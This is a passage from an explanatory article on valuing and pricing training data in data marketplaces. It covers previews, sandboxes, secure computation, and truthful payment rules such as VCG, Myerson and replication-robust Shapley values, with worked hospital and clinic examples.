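The method then chooses records, one step at a time, to keep this limit low. Suppose 90% of the cases are safe. The error is then at most about 11% with an ε of 0.001, and at most 40% with an ε of 1. With an ε of 9 the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing, because a set that wide includes a buyer who meets only the 10% of cases the model might get wrong.

Tanaka and colleagues deliberately consider only small shifts in the training data. They require the squared changes in the records' weights to add up to at most 1, which for 1,000 records means an ε of at most 0.001. For seller A, this would cover a buyer with 89% children instead of 90%. A limit for such a buyer somewhat helps a hospital that expects next year's patients to be much like this year's, but it does little for a seller whose customers could be anywhere.

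Some measures don't require a target because they describe the data itself. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026), a talk on ways to appraise training data, covers neural scaling laws, which are based on the size of a dataset, and the Vendi Score, which uses a form of entropy to measure how varied the records are. Both have diminishing returns, so a record adds less to a collection than it would to a subset of that collection. A seller can calculate these measures before meeting any buyer, but they don't show whether the data is useful, since random noise can also be large and varied.

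### A cautious floor and an asking price

Even if a seller could calculate worst-case values exactly, some buyers could gain less than those values, which Lin and colleagues suggest indicate the least that any buyer would gain. No buyer in the set can have an error above the worst-case error, but new data can reduce the worst-case error by more than it reduces a particular buyer's error. When seller A adds ten adults, with ε at 1, the worst-case error falls by 0.020, but a buyer with A's own mix gains only 0.005 and a children's hospital, which is also in the set, gains nothing.

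A true floor would be

the smallest value, over every Q in the set, of (error on Q without the data − error on Q with it)

For the ten adults, the smallest reduction in any buyer's error is zero. This smallest reduction can't exceed the worst-case value, so a seller who treats the worst-case value as a floor risks overcharging the buyers who gain least. The two are equal when all the buyers would have the same error without the data. For example, if each buyer would otherwise have an error of 1, A's original 100 records reduce every buyer's error by at least 0.953.

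The seller would still have to convert the floor into money without knowing what mistakes cost the buyer. Diehl and Wilson suggest scoring a model by its net benefit, which counts the costs and profits of the decisions it informs, and point out that uncertainty about the cost of each kind of mistake makes the data's value uncertain too. Suppose a dataset helps the model find two more cases of pneumonia per 1,000 patients but also causes ten more false alarms. If a false alarm costs a twentieth as much as a missed case, the net benefit equals that of finding 1.5 extra cases. If it costs a quarter as much, the data does more harm than good.

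A floor is also usually a poor asking price. Suppose ten hospitals value a dataset at $5,000, $15,000, $25,000 and so on up to $95,000. At $5,000 all ten will buy, and the seller earns $50,000. At $55,000 only five will buy, but the seller earns $275,000. The best price depends on how many buyers would pay each price, and the data contains no information about that.

#### Learning the price from buyers

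A seller can learn what to charge by observing demand. *Learn then Decide* (2025) proposes an auction for the first buyers and a fixed price for later ones. The seller randomly divides the bidders into two groups and uses each group's bids to set the price for the other group, so no bidder can affect the price it faces. All later buyers pay the higher of the two prices.

Suppose three hospitals in one group bid $30,000, $50,000 and $90,000, and three in the other bid $40,000, $70,000 and $80,000. A price of $50,000 would earn the most from the first group, and $70,000 the most from the second. The seller charges the first group $70,000, which one hospital accepts, and the second group $50,000, which two accept. From then on, the price is $70,000. With so few bidders, that price may be far from the right one, and it will stay wrong if later buyers have different needs from the early ones.

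*Learning to Price Homogeneous Data* (2024) studies a seller who can adjust prices over time. The records are interchangeable, so their value to a buyer depends only on how many the buyer gets, and the seller posts a price for every quantity. The seller learns a buyer's type only if that buyer makes a purchase. Lowering a price therefore reduces the revenue from a sale but makes a sale more likely, which gives the seller more information for setting later prices.

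Neither method needs a validation set or an assumption about where buyers will use their models. Buyers have to work out for themselves what the data is worth on their own cases before they decide whether to pay.

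## How can a buyer judge data without first receiving it?

A hospital can most reliably learn what a set of X-rays is worth by training a model on them and testing it on the hospital's own patients. But it needs the X-rays to do that, and once it has them it has little reason to pay. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general: buyers can't know what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Economists now call this Arrow's information paradox.

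The paradox is weaker for training data than for a secret recipe. Anyone who hears the recipe has all of it, but 200 X-rays from an archive of 40,000 are only 0.5% of the data, too few to train a good pneumonia detector. A seller can therefore show a sample and still have most of the data left to sell. The seller can also let the buyer's program run on the data without releasing the data, or the two sides can compute a score together while hiding their inputs from each other.

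In *Try Before You Buy*, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020) surveyed more than 75 marketplaces and found that almost all offered buyers only a description of the data, a price and sometimes an outdated sample.

### Comparing vendors by their previews

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, set out a way to rank vendors when the buyer has only a preview from each. They treat a vendor's data as a mixture:

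P = (1 − ε)P* + εQ

P* is the target distribution, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the share of the data that comes from Q. With an ε of 0.2, four-fifths of an archive would look like the hospital's own X-rays, and the rest might show other kinds of patients or be corrupted.

A vendor's value is minus the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and P*. The MMD is the largest gap between the two distributions in the average of any measurement, among measurements that vary smoothly enough from case to case. A program can calculate it from a rule that scores how similar two cases are:

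MMD² = average similarity within P + average similarity within P* − 2 × average similarity between P and P*

Suppose two patients have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same age group and 0 otherwise, and half of the hospital's patients are children. One vendor's records are 40% children, which is equivalent to a mixture of 80% target data and 20% extra adults. Its MMD is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Another vendor's records are 25% children, so its ε is 0.5 and its MMD is about 0.35. In the mixture model, the MMD always equals ε times the distance between Q and the target, so a vendor's value falls in proportion to both the share of its data that comes from Q and Q's distance from the target.

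The hospital sees only samples, and these differ from the full archives by chance. If no similarity exceeds 1, Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that the hospital can call one vendor better when the values of the two previews differ by more than

2 × (t + 1/√m + 1/√m′ + 2/√m*)

where m and m′ are the sizes of the previews, m* is the number of the buyer's own reference cases, and t depends on how confident the buyer wants to be. With 1,000 cases in each group and 95% confidence, the difference has to be about 0.52. The two vendors differ by only 0.21, so all three groups would need about 6,000 cases. A vendor with 40,000 X-rays would have to give away 15% of them.

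This rule is very cautious because it has to hold for every possible pair of distributions. In the example, counting the children in 100 records from each vendor would rank the two vendors correctly about 99% of the time. A buyer who knows which differences matter can judge the data from a much smaller preview.

The basic MMD, like DAVED, ignores the vendors' labels. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that trains a model on each preview and compares its predictions for the reference cases with the cases' true labels. This version requires labelled reference cases, but on a mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs it raised the correlation between the vendors' values and the accuracy of models trained on their data from 0.76 to 0.99.

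Neither version takes into account how much data the vendor has or what the buyer already owns.

### When the average vendor stands in for the target

When a buyer has no reference cases, Xu and colleagues replace the target with the equally weighted average of all the vendors' distributions. The error this causes in any vendor's value is at most the distance between that average and the true target.

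They justify equal weights with a game in which the buyer picks a vendor and an opponent shuffles the vendors, but they leave open whether another mixture would be better. If the buyer can't tell the vendors apart, no other mixture has a better worst case. For any fixed set of weights, the average distance from the target across all the ways of assigning those weights to vendors is at least the equal mixture's distance, so at least one assignment is no better than equal weights. But the best mixture available can still be far from the target.

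A children's hospital, for example, might be considering ten data vendors. Nine are general hospitals where 5% of patients are children, and the tenth treats only children. Across the ten vendors, the average share of children is 14.5%.

| Vendor | Value against the true target | Value against the average |
|---|---|---|
| General hospital | −1.34 | −0.13 |
| Children's archive | 0 | −1.21 |

The only suitable vendor ranks last. The guarantee still holds, because the average is 1.21 from the target and every value is wrong by exactly that much. Any buyer with unusual needs faces this problem, because the average represents the market's typical customer and makes the specialist vendor look like an outlier.

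In the experiments, too, results were usually worse without reference cases. The next table gives the correlation between simulated vendors' values and the performance of models trained on their data, with five or ten vendors.

| What differed between vendors | With reference cases | With the average vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs from another collection | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Share of house prices from another region | 0.90 | 0.77 |
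| Which handwritten digits were missing | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Amount of noise added to the digits | 0.96 | −0.17 |

In the noise test, one vendor had clean images and the other nine had increasing amounts of noise. The average vendor's images were moderately noisy, so clean ones counted as unusual. The 0.56 for missing digits is also fragile, because a rival method that uses the square of the same distance scored −0.89, even though in theory it should rank the vendors identically.

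The average also gives little protection if the best vendor misreports. When the one vendor whose data matched the target added noise to its preview, no other preview was good enough to expose the change.

### The Bayesian method of 2026

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, published in April, give each vendor a weight instead of a distance. All vendors start with equal weights. The buyer trains a small model on each preview and scores how well its outputs predict the labels of the reference cases. Each vendor's weight is then proportional to

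starting weight × exp(score / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the scores count. They suggest setting τ to 1/log₂ of the number of vendors, which is 1 for two vendors. If those two score −0.5 and −1.0, their weights are 62% and 38%.

The buyer uses the weights to decide how much each vendor's records count in training. These weights are not prices, because every vendor's weight shrinks when another vendor joins.

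In the main test, five simulated annotators with error rates from 0% to 80% labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. A model trained with the Bayesian weights was 77.9% accurate, compared with 76.0% for weights based on MMD and 74.4% for equal weights. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how closely the weights followed the accuracy of models trained on each annotator's data.

| Reference cases | Bayesian method | MMD |
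|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Unlabelled | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| None (all previews pooled) | 0.87 | 0.85 |

These correlations come from five annotators and one collection of photographs, with τ set to the value that worked best for the Bayesian method. Under those conditions, a gap of 0.02 is negligible and a gap of 0.07 is weak evidence.

The Bayesian method did better with no reference set than with an unlabelled one because the pooled previews have labels, and about 60% of them are correct. The wrong labels are scattered at random over the other categories, so the pool as a whole still indicates the right answers. The children's hospital would not get this benefit from pooling, because the nine general hospitals all differ from it in the same direction.

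### Sending the program to the data

Previews reveal some of the data and may be too small to train a useful model. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris propose that the marketplace run the buyer's program on each full dataset in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the buyer can't copy anything. The buyer learns only how accurate each resulting model is. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris named Otonomo, Caruso and Battlefin among the marketplaces that already had such environments in 2020.

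The simpler version of Try Before You Buy tests each dataset once instead of testing every combination, so 16 datasets take 16 training runs. The buyer purchases the most profitable dataset, estimates what each of the others would add, and keeps buying until the next one no longer seems worth its price. In the assisted version, the marketplace retests the remaining datasets together with the data already bought, which takes at most 136 runs.

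The three clinics show why retesting matters. Suppose each charges $60,000 and the hospital values a point at $30,000. Alone, A and B would each add 10 points and C would add 6. After buying A, the simpler version estimates that B would add about 2.9 points, worth $86,000, so it buys B, which adds nothing. Because each estimate depends on the result of the last purchase, the program then estimates that C would add nothing too, and it stops at 10 points. The assisted version finds that C would add 4 points to A, so it buys C and reaches 14 points for the same $120,000.

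The simpler version did better than this on real data. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris treated Chicago's 15 largest taxi companies, and all the smaller ones together, as 16 sellers of ride records. The buyer wanted to forecast hourly demand in one district. When prices were unrelated to value, both versions earned more than 90% of the profit of a buyer who knew the accuracy of every combination. The researchers treated a forecast's accuracy as its value in money. They also measured profit on the same two weeks that had guided the purchases, so some of that success may be due to chance.

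Trials of single datasets work worst when the buyer needs a minimum improvement in performance. If the hospital can't use the software until it gains 12 points, each clinic's data looks worthless on its own. For this reason, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris let the buyer accept a limited loss on early purchases, but the buyer has to decide how much to risk without knowing which combination of datasets will reach the minimum.

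Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the sandbox, which holds the seller's data and the buyer's program. A dishonest buyer could submit a program that leaks information about the data through its reported accuracy. An accuracy reported to three decimal places has only about a thousand possible values, so copying even one X-ray this way would take an enormous number of trials. But a single trial could reveal whether a particular patient is in the archive, if the program is written to score 1 when it finds that patient and 0 otherwise. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris recommend limiting the number of trials, which prevents the copying but not the single-trial check for a patient.

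### Asking for summary figures

Amiri and colleagues propose a way to judge data without a sandbox or model training. The buyer calculates the principal components of its own data, the directions in which its records vary most, and sends them to the seller. The seller replies with the variance of its own records in each direction. For each direction, the buyer divides the smaller of the two variances, its own and the seller's, by the larger. The geometric mean of these ratios is the data's relevance. Diversity is the geometric mean of the difference between the two variances divided by the larger one.

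In an example from Amiri and colleagues, the buyer's variances are 1.01 and 0.23 and the seller's are 0.53 and 0.47. Relevance and diversity both come to about 0.5, the balance they suggest many buyers may want. The calculation is quick and doesn't require the seller to show the buyer any records.

The two scores can mislead even if everyone is honest. A seller whose records vary twice as much as the buyer's in every direction gets 0.5 on both scores. A seller whose records vary half as much gets the same result, though those records mostly repeat what the buyer has. The scores also leave out labels, so replacing careful diagnoses with random ones wouldn't change them.

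The seller doesn't see the buyer's variances, so Amiri and colleagues argue that it can't work out which false answers would produce the result it wants. This makes it harder to lie strategically, but the buyer still can't tell from the scores whether an answer is true. The buyer also has to share its principal components, which Nguyen and Nguyen regard as a privacy risk that calls for a trusted broker.

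### Computing a score on hidden data

Cryptography can replace much of this trust. In secure multi-party computation, each party splits every number into random-looking pieces. The number 7 might become 12 and −5, with one party holding each piece. Neither piece reveals the 7 on its own. The parties can still add hidden numbers by adding their pieces, and they can multiply them with the help of some extra random numbers.

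Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, published in November, use this technique to value a seller's dataset for a buyer's model:

1. The seller publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that reveals nothing about the dataset but would no longer match if the seller changed it.
2. The seller splits its data into pieces, and the buyer does the same with its model and labelled test cases. The program checks the seller's pieces against the commitment.
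3. The parties estimate how training on the seller's data would move the model's parameters, and how training on the buyer's test cases would move them.
4. They calculate how far the first change goes in the direction of the second, and reveal only the resulting score.

The trading platform supplies the random numbers in advance and sees none of the data. If either party departs from the procedure, the other can detect it and stop.

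The third step replaces training with an approximation, because training under encryption would take far too long. Without encryption, the scores correlated at about 0.83 to 0.97 with a measure of how well the data transferred to the buyer's task, although each comparison covered only five or six datasets. The method gives higher scores to data from which the model would learn the same things as from the buyer's test cases, so it gives no credit to data that prepares the model for patients missing from those cases.

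The secure calculation took 8,572 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) and required 6,674 gigabytes of communication. Wang and colleagues ran it on one server that simulated a very fast local network. Sending that much data over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take about 15 hours.

They describe this as the time for one batch of data, and their tests without encryption used batches of 32 records. If the secure run also used batches of 32 and the time grew in proportion to the number of records, valuing 40,000 X-rays would take about four months. They used a single processor thread and no graphics chips, so the calculation could be made faster. But the model was ViT-Tiny, the smallest of the four image models they tried, and the calculation covered only its last attention layer. At this speed, secure valuation suits a small, expensive dataset better than a large archive, and it isn't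 yet practical for large language models.

#### What the cryptography leaves open

The commitment guarantees that the seller delivers the dataset it tested, but not that the records are real or that the seller has the right to sell them. Inventing records that score well is harder when the seller doesn't know the buyer's model or test cases.

The hospital buying the data can also cheat, because the procedure doesn't check whether the test cases resemble the hospital's real patients. If the price depends on the score, the hospital could lower it by submitting cases on which the X-rays help little. It could also choose test cases so that each score reveals something about what the archive contains. If the platform colludes with either party, the other party's inputs are no longer safe.

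Even an honest score affects the bargaining when both sides see it. If a seller learns that its images would add three points and can guess what a point is worth to a hospital, the seller knows roughly how much to ask.

### Does the delivery match the preview?

The guarantees for previews depend on the vendor drawing the records at random from what it will deliver. A vendor that chooses its own preview has an incentive to pick the clearest images and the most careful labels. Comparing distributions cannot correct for that, so a buyer should treat such a preview as an advertisement.

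SecDVA's first step suggests a remedy that needs no encrypted training. The vendor publishes a commitment to every record, the buyer picks record numbers at random, and the vendor reveals those records. After the sale, the buyer can check the whole delivery against the commitments. If 5% of the archive is junk, a random preview of 60 records will include at least one bad record about 95% of the time, though the buyer still has to recognise it.

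Random previews are less informative about rare cases. In an archive where 1% of patients have pneumonia, a preview of 200 X-rays will include no pneumonia cases about 13% of the time and will seldom include more than a few. A hospital that wants the archive for its pneumonia cases could have the vendor commit to the diagnoses too, then request a random sample of those cases.

Commitments don't help with subscriptions, because next year's records don't exist yet. A subscriber can instead revalue each delivery. One version of Nguyen and Nguyen's method updates the weights with each new batch, without needing the earlier batches. In a test where annotators swapped error rates at each of four steps, updating the weights produced more accurate models than keeping the initial weights. But the subscriber has already paid for a bad batch by the time it notices the decline, so a short contract or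 a right to a refund may protect it better than any preview.

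## Do these payment rules reward honest sellers and buyers?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that participants report honestly. But a seller could exaggerate the cost of supplying its data, list the same records twice or invent records, and a buyer could submit test cases that understate how much the data helps. A payment rule is truthful if no participant gains by misreporting costs or values. Rules that pay sellers the leave-one-out or Shapley value of their data are not truthful in this sense.

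### Sellers who exaggerate their costs

Supplying data costs its owner something even when the records already exist, because staff have to remove patients' names and a leak could lead to a lawsuit. Usually only the seller knows this cost. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025), previously titled *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, studies a platform that asks sellers for their costs and then buys the data for which the buyers' gain exceeds the reported costs by the most.

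Suppose two clinics own equivalent datasets. Either dataset is worth $100,000 to a hospital, and having both is worth no more. Supplying the data costs the first clinic $30,000 and the second $50,000, so the platform should buy from the first.

If the first clinic withdrew, the hospital would still get 100 from the second, so the first clinic's leave-one-out payment is 0 and it would lose 30 by reporting honestly. Under the Shapley formula, each clinic gets 50 whether or not the hospital uses its data, so the first clinic would gain 20 by reporting honestly. If it instead claims a cost of 60, the platform buys from the second clinic, and the first gets 50 for supplying nothing. The second clinic could do the same by claiming, for example, 70, as long as its claim stays below 100.

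Fan and colleagues simulated a market with one buyer and three sellers, and calculated what a seller with a true cost factor of 5 would earn by claiming different values. It earned the most by claiming 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. Claiming 8 raised the sum of the buyer's error and the sellers' costs by 8%. The numbers were invented, but the incentive to overstate costs is general. When one seller claims a higher cost, the platform takes less of its data and more of the others'. The others' extra data improves the buyer's model, and the first seller's leave-one-out payment includes that improvement without subtracting what the others spent. If the datasets complement each other, the effect can reverse and reward a seller for understating its cost.

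#### VCG and Myerson payments

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, corrects this by counting the other sellers' costs:

payment to j = (buyers' value − other sellers' costs, with j) − (buyers' value − other sellers' costs, without j)

With the first clinic in the market, the hospital gets 100 and the second clinic spends nothing, for a net of 100. Without the first clinic, the hospital still gets 100 but the second clinic spends 50, for a net of 50. The first clinic is therefore paid the difference, 100 − 50 = 50. The second clinic is paid 0 because the hospital would buy from the first clinic whether or not the second was in the market.

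| Payment rule | First clinic's gain if honest | First clinic's gain if it claims 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −30 | 0 |
| Shapley | 20 | 50 |
| VCG or Myerson | 20 | 0 |

The first clinic can't raise its payment by claiming a cost of 40 instead of 30, because the payment depends on the second clinic's cost. The second clinic could win the sale by claiming a cost of 20, but it would be paid only 30 for data that costs it 50 to supply.

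The Myerson payment is the seller's version of the rule that Agarwal and colleagues use to charge buyers. If f(u) is the amount of data the platform would take from a seller who claimed a cost of u, a seller who claims c gets

c × f(c) + ∫ f(u) du, with u running from c to infinity

The first clinic sells one dataset at any claim below 50 and none above, so it gets 30 + 20 = 50 again. Fan and colleagues prove that this is the smallest payment that makes honesty the best choice and never leaves a seller with a loss. They also prove that it equals the VCG payment when the platform can vary the amounts of data freely. The two payments are equal in other cases too, including the clinics' all-or-nothing sale, because any two truthful rules that buy the same data can differ only by a fixed sum for each seller, and both of these rules pay nothing to a seller whose cost is too high.

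Both payments take a lot of computation. For VCG, the platform has to train a model without each seller's data in turn. For Myerson, it has to work out the best purchase for every higher cost a seller might have claimed.

A platform could instead estimate the costs itself. *NH-CROP* (2026) describes a program that prices text data and can pay for a better estimate of a dataset's privacy and access costs before setting a price. In four of the five simulated markets, the program never bought a better estimate. Exact cost figures would have raised its profit considerably, but it could seldom predict when a better estimate would change the price enough to justify paying for it.

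### Listing the same data twice

Sellers can also exploit the Shapley formula through replication, which means listing copies of the same data as if they were separate datasets. If only clinics A and C from the earlier example are selling, their images add 10 and 6 accuracy points alone and 14 together, so A's Shapley value is 9 and C's is 5. If A's owner lists the images k times under different names, C comes before all the copies in one order out of every k + 1 and adds 6 points. In the other orders it adds 4. C's value is therefore 4 + 2/(k + 1), and A's owner gets the rest of the 14 points:

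10 − 2/(k + 1)

One extra copy raises the owner's total from 9 to 9.33 and lowers C's value from 5 to 4.67, though the model is no better.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens whenever datasets have diminishing returns. Each copy raises the owner's Shapley total towards the value of the data on its own, which is 10 here, and the first copy adds the most. Banzhaf and leave-one-out values don't reward copying. The table shows the total for A's owner under these formulas and two others designed to resist copying.

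| Times A is listed | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out | Robust Shapley | Shapley with similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9.33 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 9.50 | 6.75 | 0 | 4.50 | 2.38 |

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues propose the Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to contributions to small collections. They reduce this weight because a copy earns credit only if it arrives before the other copies, which happens mostly when few datasets have arrived. C's owner also loses when A appears twice, because C's value falls from 5 to 3.67, and 4.33 of the 14 points go to nobody.

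#### The similarity penalty

Agarwal and colleagues multiply each listing's Shapley value by

exp(−λ × total similarity to all the other listings)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 only for identical data. They prove that setting λ to the natural logarithm of 2 is enough to make copying unprofitable, apart from a small error that comes from estimating the Shapley values. Each exact copy on the market then halves a listing's payment. The last column of the table uses this λ and treats A and C as completely dissimilar.

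The penalty also applies to honest sellers who happen to have similar data, like clinics A and B. In the market with all three clinics, each was due $52,500. If C's images are unlike theirs, the penalty cuts A's and B's payments to $26,250 each, and a third of the hospital's money reaches no seller. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) criticise the penalty for this reason in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*.

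The penalty for similar data can even hurt an honest seller more than one who copies. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which two sellers have identical data and the penalty's strength, λ, is 1. Each seller gets 18% of the revenue. If one of them also lists a copy, its total falls to 9%, but the honest seller's share falls to 4.5%. Small similarities also add up across a large market. With 100 listings, a similarity of 0.1 between every pair and a λ of about 0.7, each seller would keep about a thousandth of its Shapley value.

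Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform that doesn't know which seller posted each listing can't both pay out all the revenue and make copying unprofitable. Suppose three identical listings could come either from three sellers or from two sellers, one of whom has listed twice. The platform has to treat the listings alike, so if it pays out everything, each earns a third. In the second case, the seller who listed twice gets two-thirds of the revenue instead of half.

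Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to the full payment has the same problem. When A appears twice, the Banzhaf totals are 9 for its owner and 4.5 for C. Scaling them up to 14 gives A's owner 9.33, the same as the Shapley formula. Without rescaling, a platform that keeps the leftover money profits from duplicates, while a buyer who gets it back would gain by planting copies.

#### Altered copies and entry fees

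A seller may disguise the copies. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues show that small changes earn the seller little extra under the robust formulas if each altered copy adds almost nothing to the others. But *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) lists harder cases, such as paraphrased text, synthetic variants and archives that a seller splits among shell companies. If half of A's images train a model almost as well as all of them do, listing the halves separately has nearly the same effect as copying, even though the halves share no images.

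Ohrimenko and colleagues charge every participant an entry fee instead. In their market, each participant supplies data and also receives the finished model, so someone who joins under two names pays for the model twice. Suppose dataset A alone gives 80% accuracy, dataset C alone gives 70%, and together they give 90%. At $10,000 per percentage point, A's owner pays $100,000 for the ten-point improvement and receives $162,500 for the data, a net gain of $62,500. If the owner joins twice, it pays $200,000 and receives about $236,000, a net gain of only about $36,000.

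Their proof assumes that each dataset helps more when others are present, the opposite of diminishing returns. They say this assumption isn't necessary, and the example works without it. They also assume that copies leave the model unchanged. In a test with handwritten digits, adding as many as 50 copies of one participant's images lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The fee suits hospitals that pool their records to train a shared model, but it would discourage a clinic that only wants to sell.

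### Data made to fit the test

Scores that depend only on the seller's own data are easy to inflate. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) discusses two such scores: information gain, which measures how much the data reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, and volume, which grows as the inputs become more varied. A seller can raise information gain by adding copies or invented records, and can raise volume by adding varied invented records. In the cases the paper considers, neither score depends on the labels, so a list of houses gets the same score with made-up prices as with real ones. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) reports that sellers can also inflate scores meant to pick out unusual, informative records, even without knowing what distribution the data came from.

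The usual remedy is to base the score on something the sellers don't know, such as held-back test cases or other sellers' data. If a hospital published the 200 labelled X-rays it would use for scoring, a seller could add copies of them to its archive. A model that copies the answer of the most similar training image would then get a perfect score but be no better at reading the next patient's X-ray. A seller can also learn about secret cases by submitting many versions of its data and watching the score change. The platform can prevent this by limiting submissions and using fresh cases to set the payment.

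When sellers calculate their own scores, a buyer can use decoys to detect inflated ones. In Amiri and colleagues' method, the seller reports how much its records vary in directions that the buyer chooses. *Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets* (2024) suggests adding decoy directions that are random or come from irrelevant data. The seller doesn't know which directions matter to the buyer, so if it inflates every answer, its figures for the decoys will be suspiciously high.

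Even when the test cases are secret, scoring a model by its accuracy doesn't always penalize a seller for altering data. Suppose a seller's records imply that a certain kind of patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the seller duplicates some records to make it look like 90%. The model answers "pneumonia" either way, so its accuracy stays the same. If the true chance is 70%, a score based on the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer would be lower for the altered records, averaging −0.76 instead of −0.61.

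*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) extends this idea to whole datasets. If d is the seller's data, t is the test data and θ stands for the model's parameters, the value is

log ∫ p(θ|d) × p(θ|t) / p(θ) dθ

One payment rule scores a seller's data by the logarithm of how many times more probable the test data becomes once you know the seller's data. The score is high when both datasets point to the same model parameters, θ. A seller can't raise its expected score by altering its records, provided that the two datasets are independent given θ and the platform starts from the right assumptions about θ. Calculating the score requires an integral over θ, which is hard to compute even for many simple models.

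### Invented records

When there are no test cases, a platform can compare sellers with one another. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market where buyers want to know an average, such as average resting heart rate. The platform asks sellers to collect measurements but can't see whether they do.

They prove that no useful rule can make honesty a seller's best choice regardless of what the others do. If nobody else collects data, a seller can draw fake measurements from any bell curve, and the platform has no other data to compare them with. Their rule instead makes honesty the best choice as long as the other sellers are honest, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The platform buys nearly all the data from the cheapest seller and a single record from the second cheapest. The payments depend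 partly on the difference between the two sellers' averages. A seller who invents data doesn't know the true average, so it can expect a larger difference than an honest seller.

This check costs very little. If the two sellers charge $10 and $12 a record and the buyers need 100 records, the one record used for the check adds $2 to a bill of $1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can produce a higher profit.

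But one record is a noisy check. Suppose the platform deducts a multiple of the squared difference between the averages and adds a fixed sum to cover the deduction an honest seller should expect. If the measurements have a variance of 1, the multiple has to be about 98,000 to make it worthwhile for the first seller to collect all 99 records. Its payment would then have a standard deviation of about $140,000, for work that costs $990. The buyers' prices would vary too, because they fund the payments to sellers. If each seller collected 50 records, the standard deviation would be about $1,400. The extra cost would be $100 instead of $2, but a real platform would probably still prefer this arrangement.

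The comparison also assumes that the sellers draw their data from the same population. A children's hospital would look dishonest next to a general hospital, because children's hearts beat faster. Two dishonest sellers could also agree on the same false average.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and Chen, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the data follows a particular kind of curve. Its method is based on the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical measure that compares the share of records below each possible value in two datasets and averages the squared gaps. The test can therefore expose invented data that has the right average but the wrong spread. The paper tests the method on simulated data and on real text and images. Honesty is again the best strategy only if the others are honest, and in some settings it is only approximately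 the best.

Sellers may also exaggerate the quality of real data. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction based on cost per unit of information. Suppose one seller's measurements cost $10 each and have a variance of 4, and another's cost $15 and have a variance of 2. Cost times variance is 40 for the first and 30 for the second, so the second seller wins. It receives $20 a record, the price at which the two would tie, and has no reason to misreport its cost. If only the sellers know the variance, the buyer estimates it from the records it buys to check the winner's claim. A seller then does nearly as well as possible by claiming slightly lower quality than it has and adding a small markup.

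Checking records is harder in federated learning, where the records stay with their owners and each owner does part of the training. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) considers owners who make their data seem more valuable by using different records for different combinations of datasets. According to *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, this attack works against Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values.

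### Buyers who understate what they gain

When Agarwal and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best, they assume that buyers don't alter their prediction task, which includes the test cases.

The hospital in the earlier example paid $157,500 for a gain of 10.5 points. Suppose it had secretly reversed the labels on a randomly chosen quarter of its test cases. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this would have halved the measured gain, so the hospital would have paid $78,750 for the same model. It would also have had a reason to overbid. By bidding $40,000 a point, it would have gotten all 14 points for $140,000, leaving a surplus of $280,000, compared with $157,500 if it had been honest about both its labels and its bid.

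The platform may not be able to prove that the hospital cheated. The noise that Shen, Yang and Liu added to test inputs also shrinks Shapley values, and a hospital could say that it added noise to protect its patients' privacy.

Ohrimenko and colleagues try to keep buyers from benefiting by misreporting their task. They train each buyer's model to do well on the task it submitted and badly on the other tasks in the market. A hospital that wanted to detect pneumonia but asked for a model for broken bones would get one that was poor at detecting pneumonia. In their test with handwritten digits, each of ten participants asked for a model to recognise two digits. The models worked well on those digits, were mediocre on tasks that shared one of them, and were useless on tasks that shared neither.

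This protection has a serious drawback for a buyer who doesn't know what cases it will face. If the developer makes a model bad at everything outside the submitted task, the model will also work poorly for an honest hospital whose patients change next year. The method also does little about reversed test labels if the platform trains the model on the sellers' correctly labelled images. An independent auditor would address that problem more directly by drawing the test cases from the hospital's records and having doctors label them.

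### Who pays for honesty?

In the example of the two clinics, the hospital pays 50 for data that costs 30 to supply. It has to pay the extra 20 to get the first clinic to reveal its cost. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) applies a result of Myerson's to a buyer who knows only the likely range of sellers' costs. Under the cheapest truthful rule, the buyer's expected payment is the amount it buys times a "virtual cost", which is higher than the real cost. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the virtual cost is twice the real cost. With two such clinics, the lower cost averages 33, and the hospital pays the higher cost, which averages 67.

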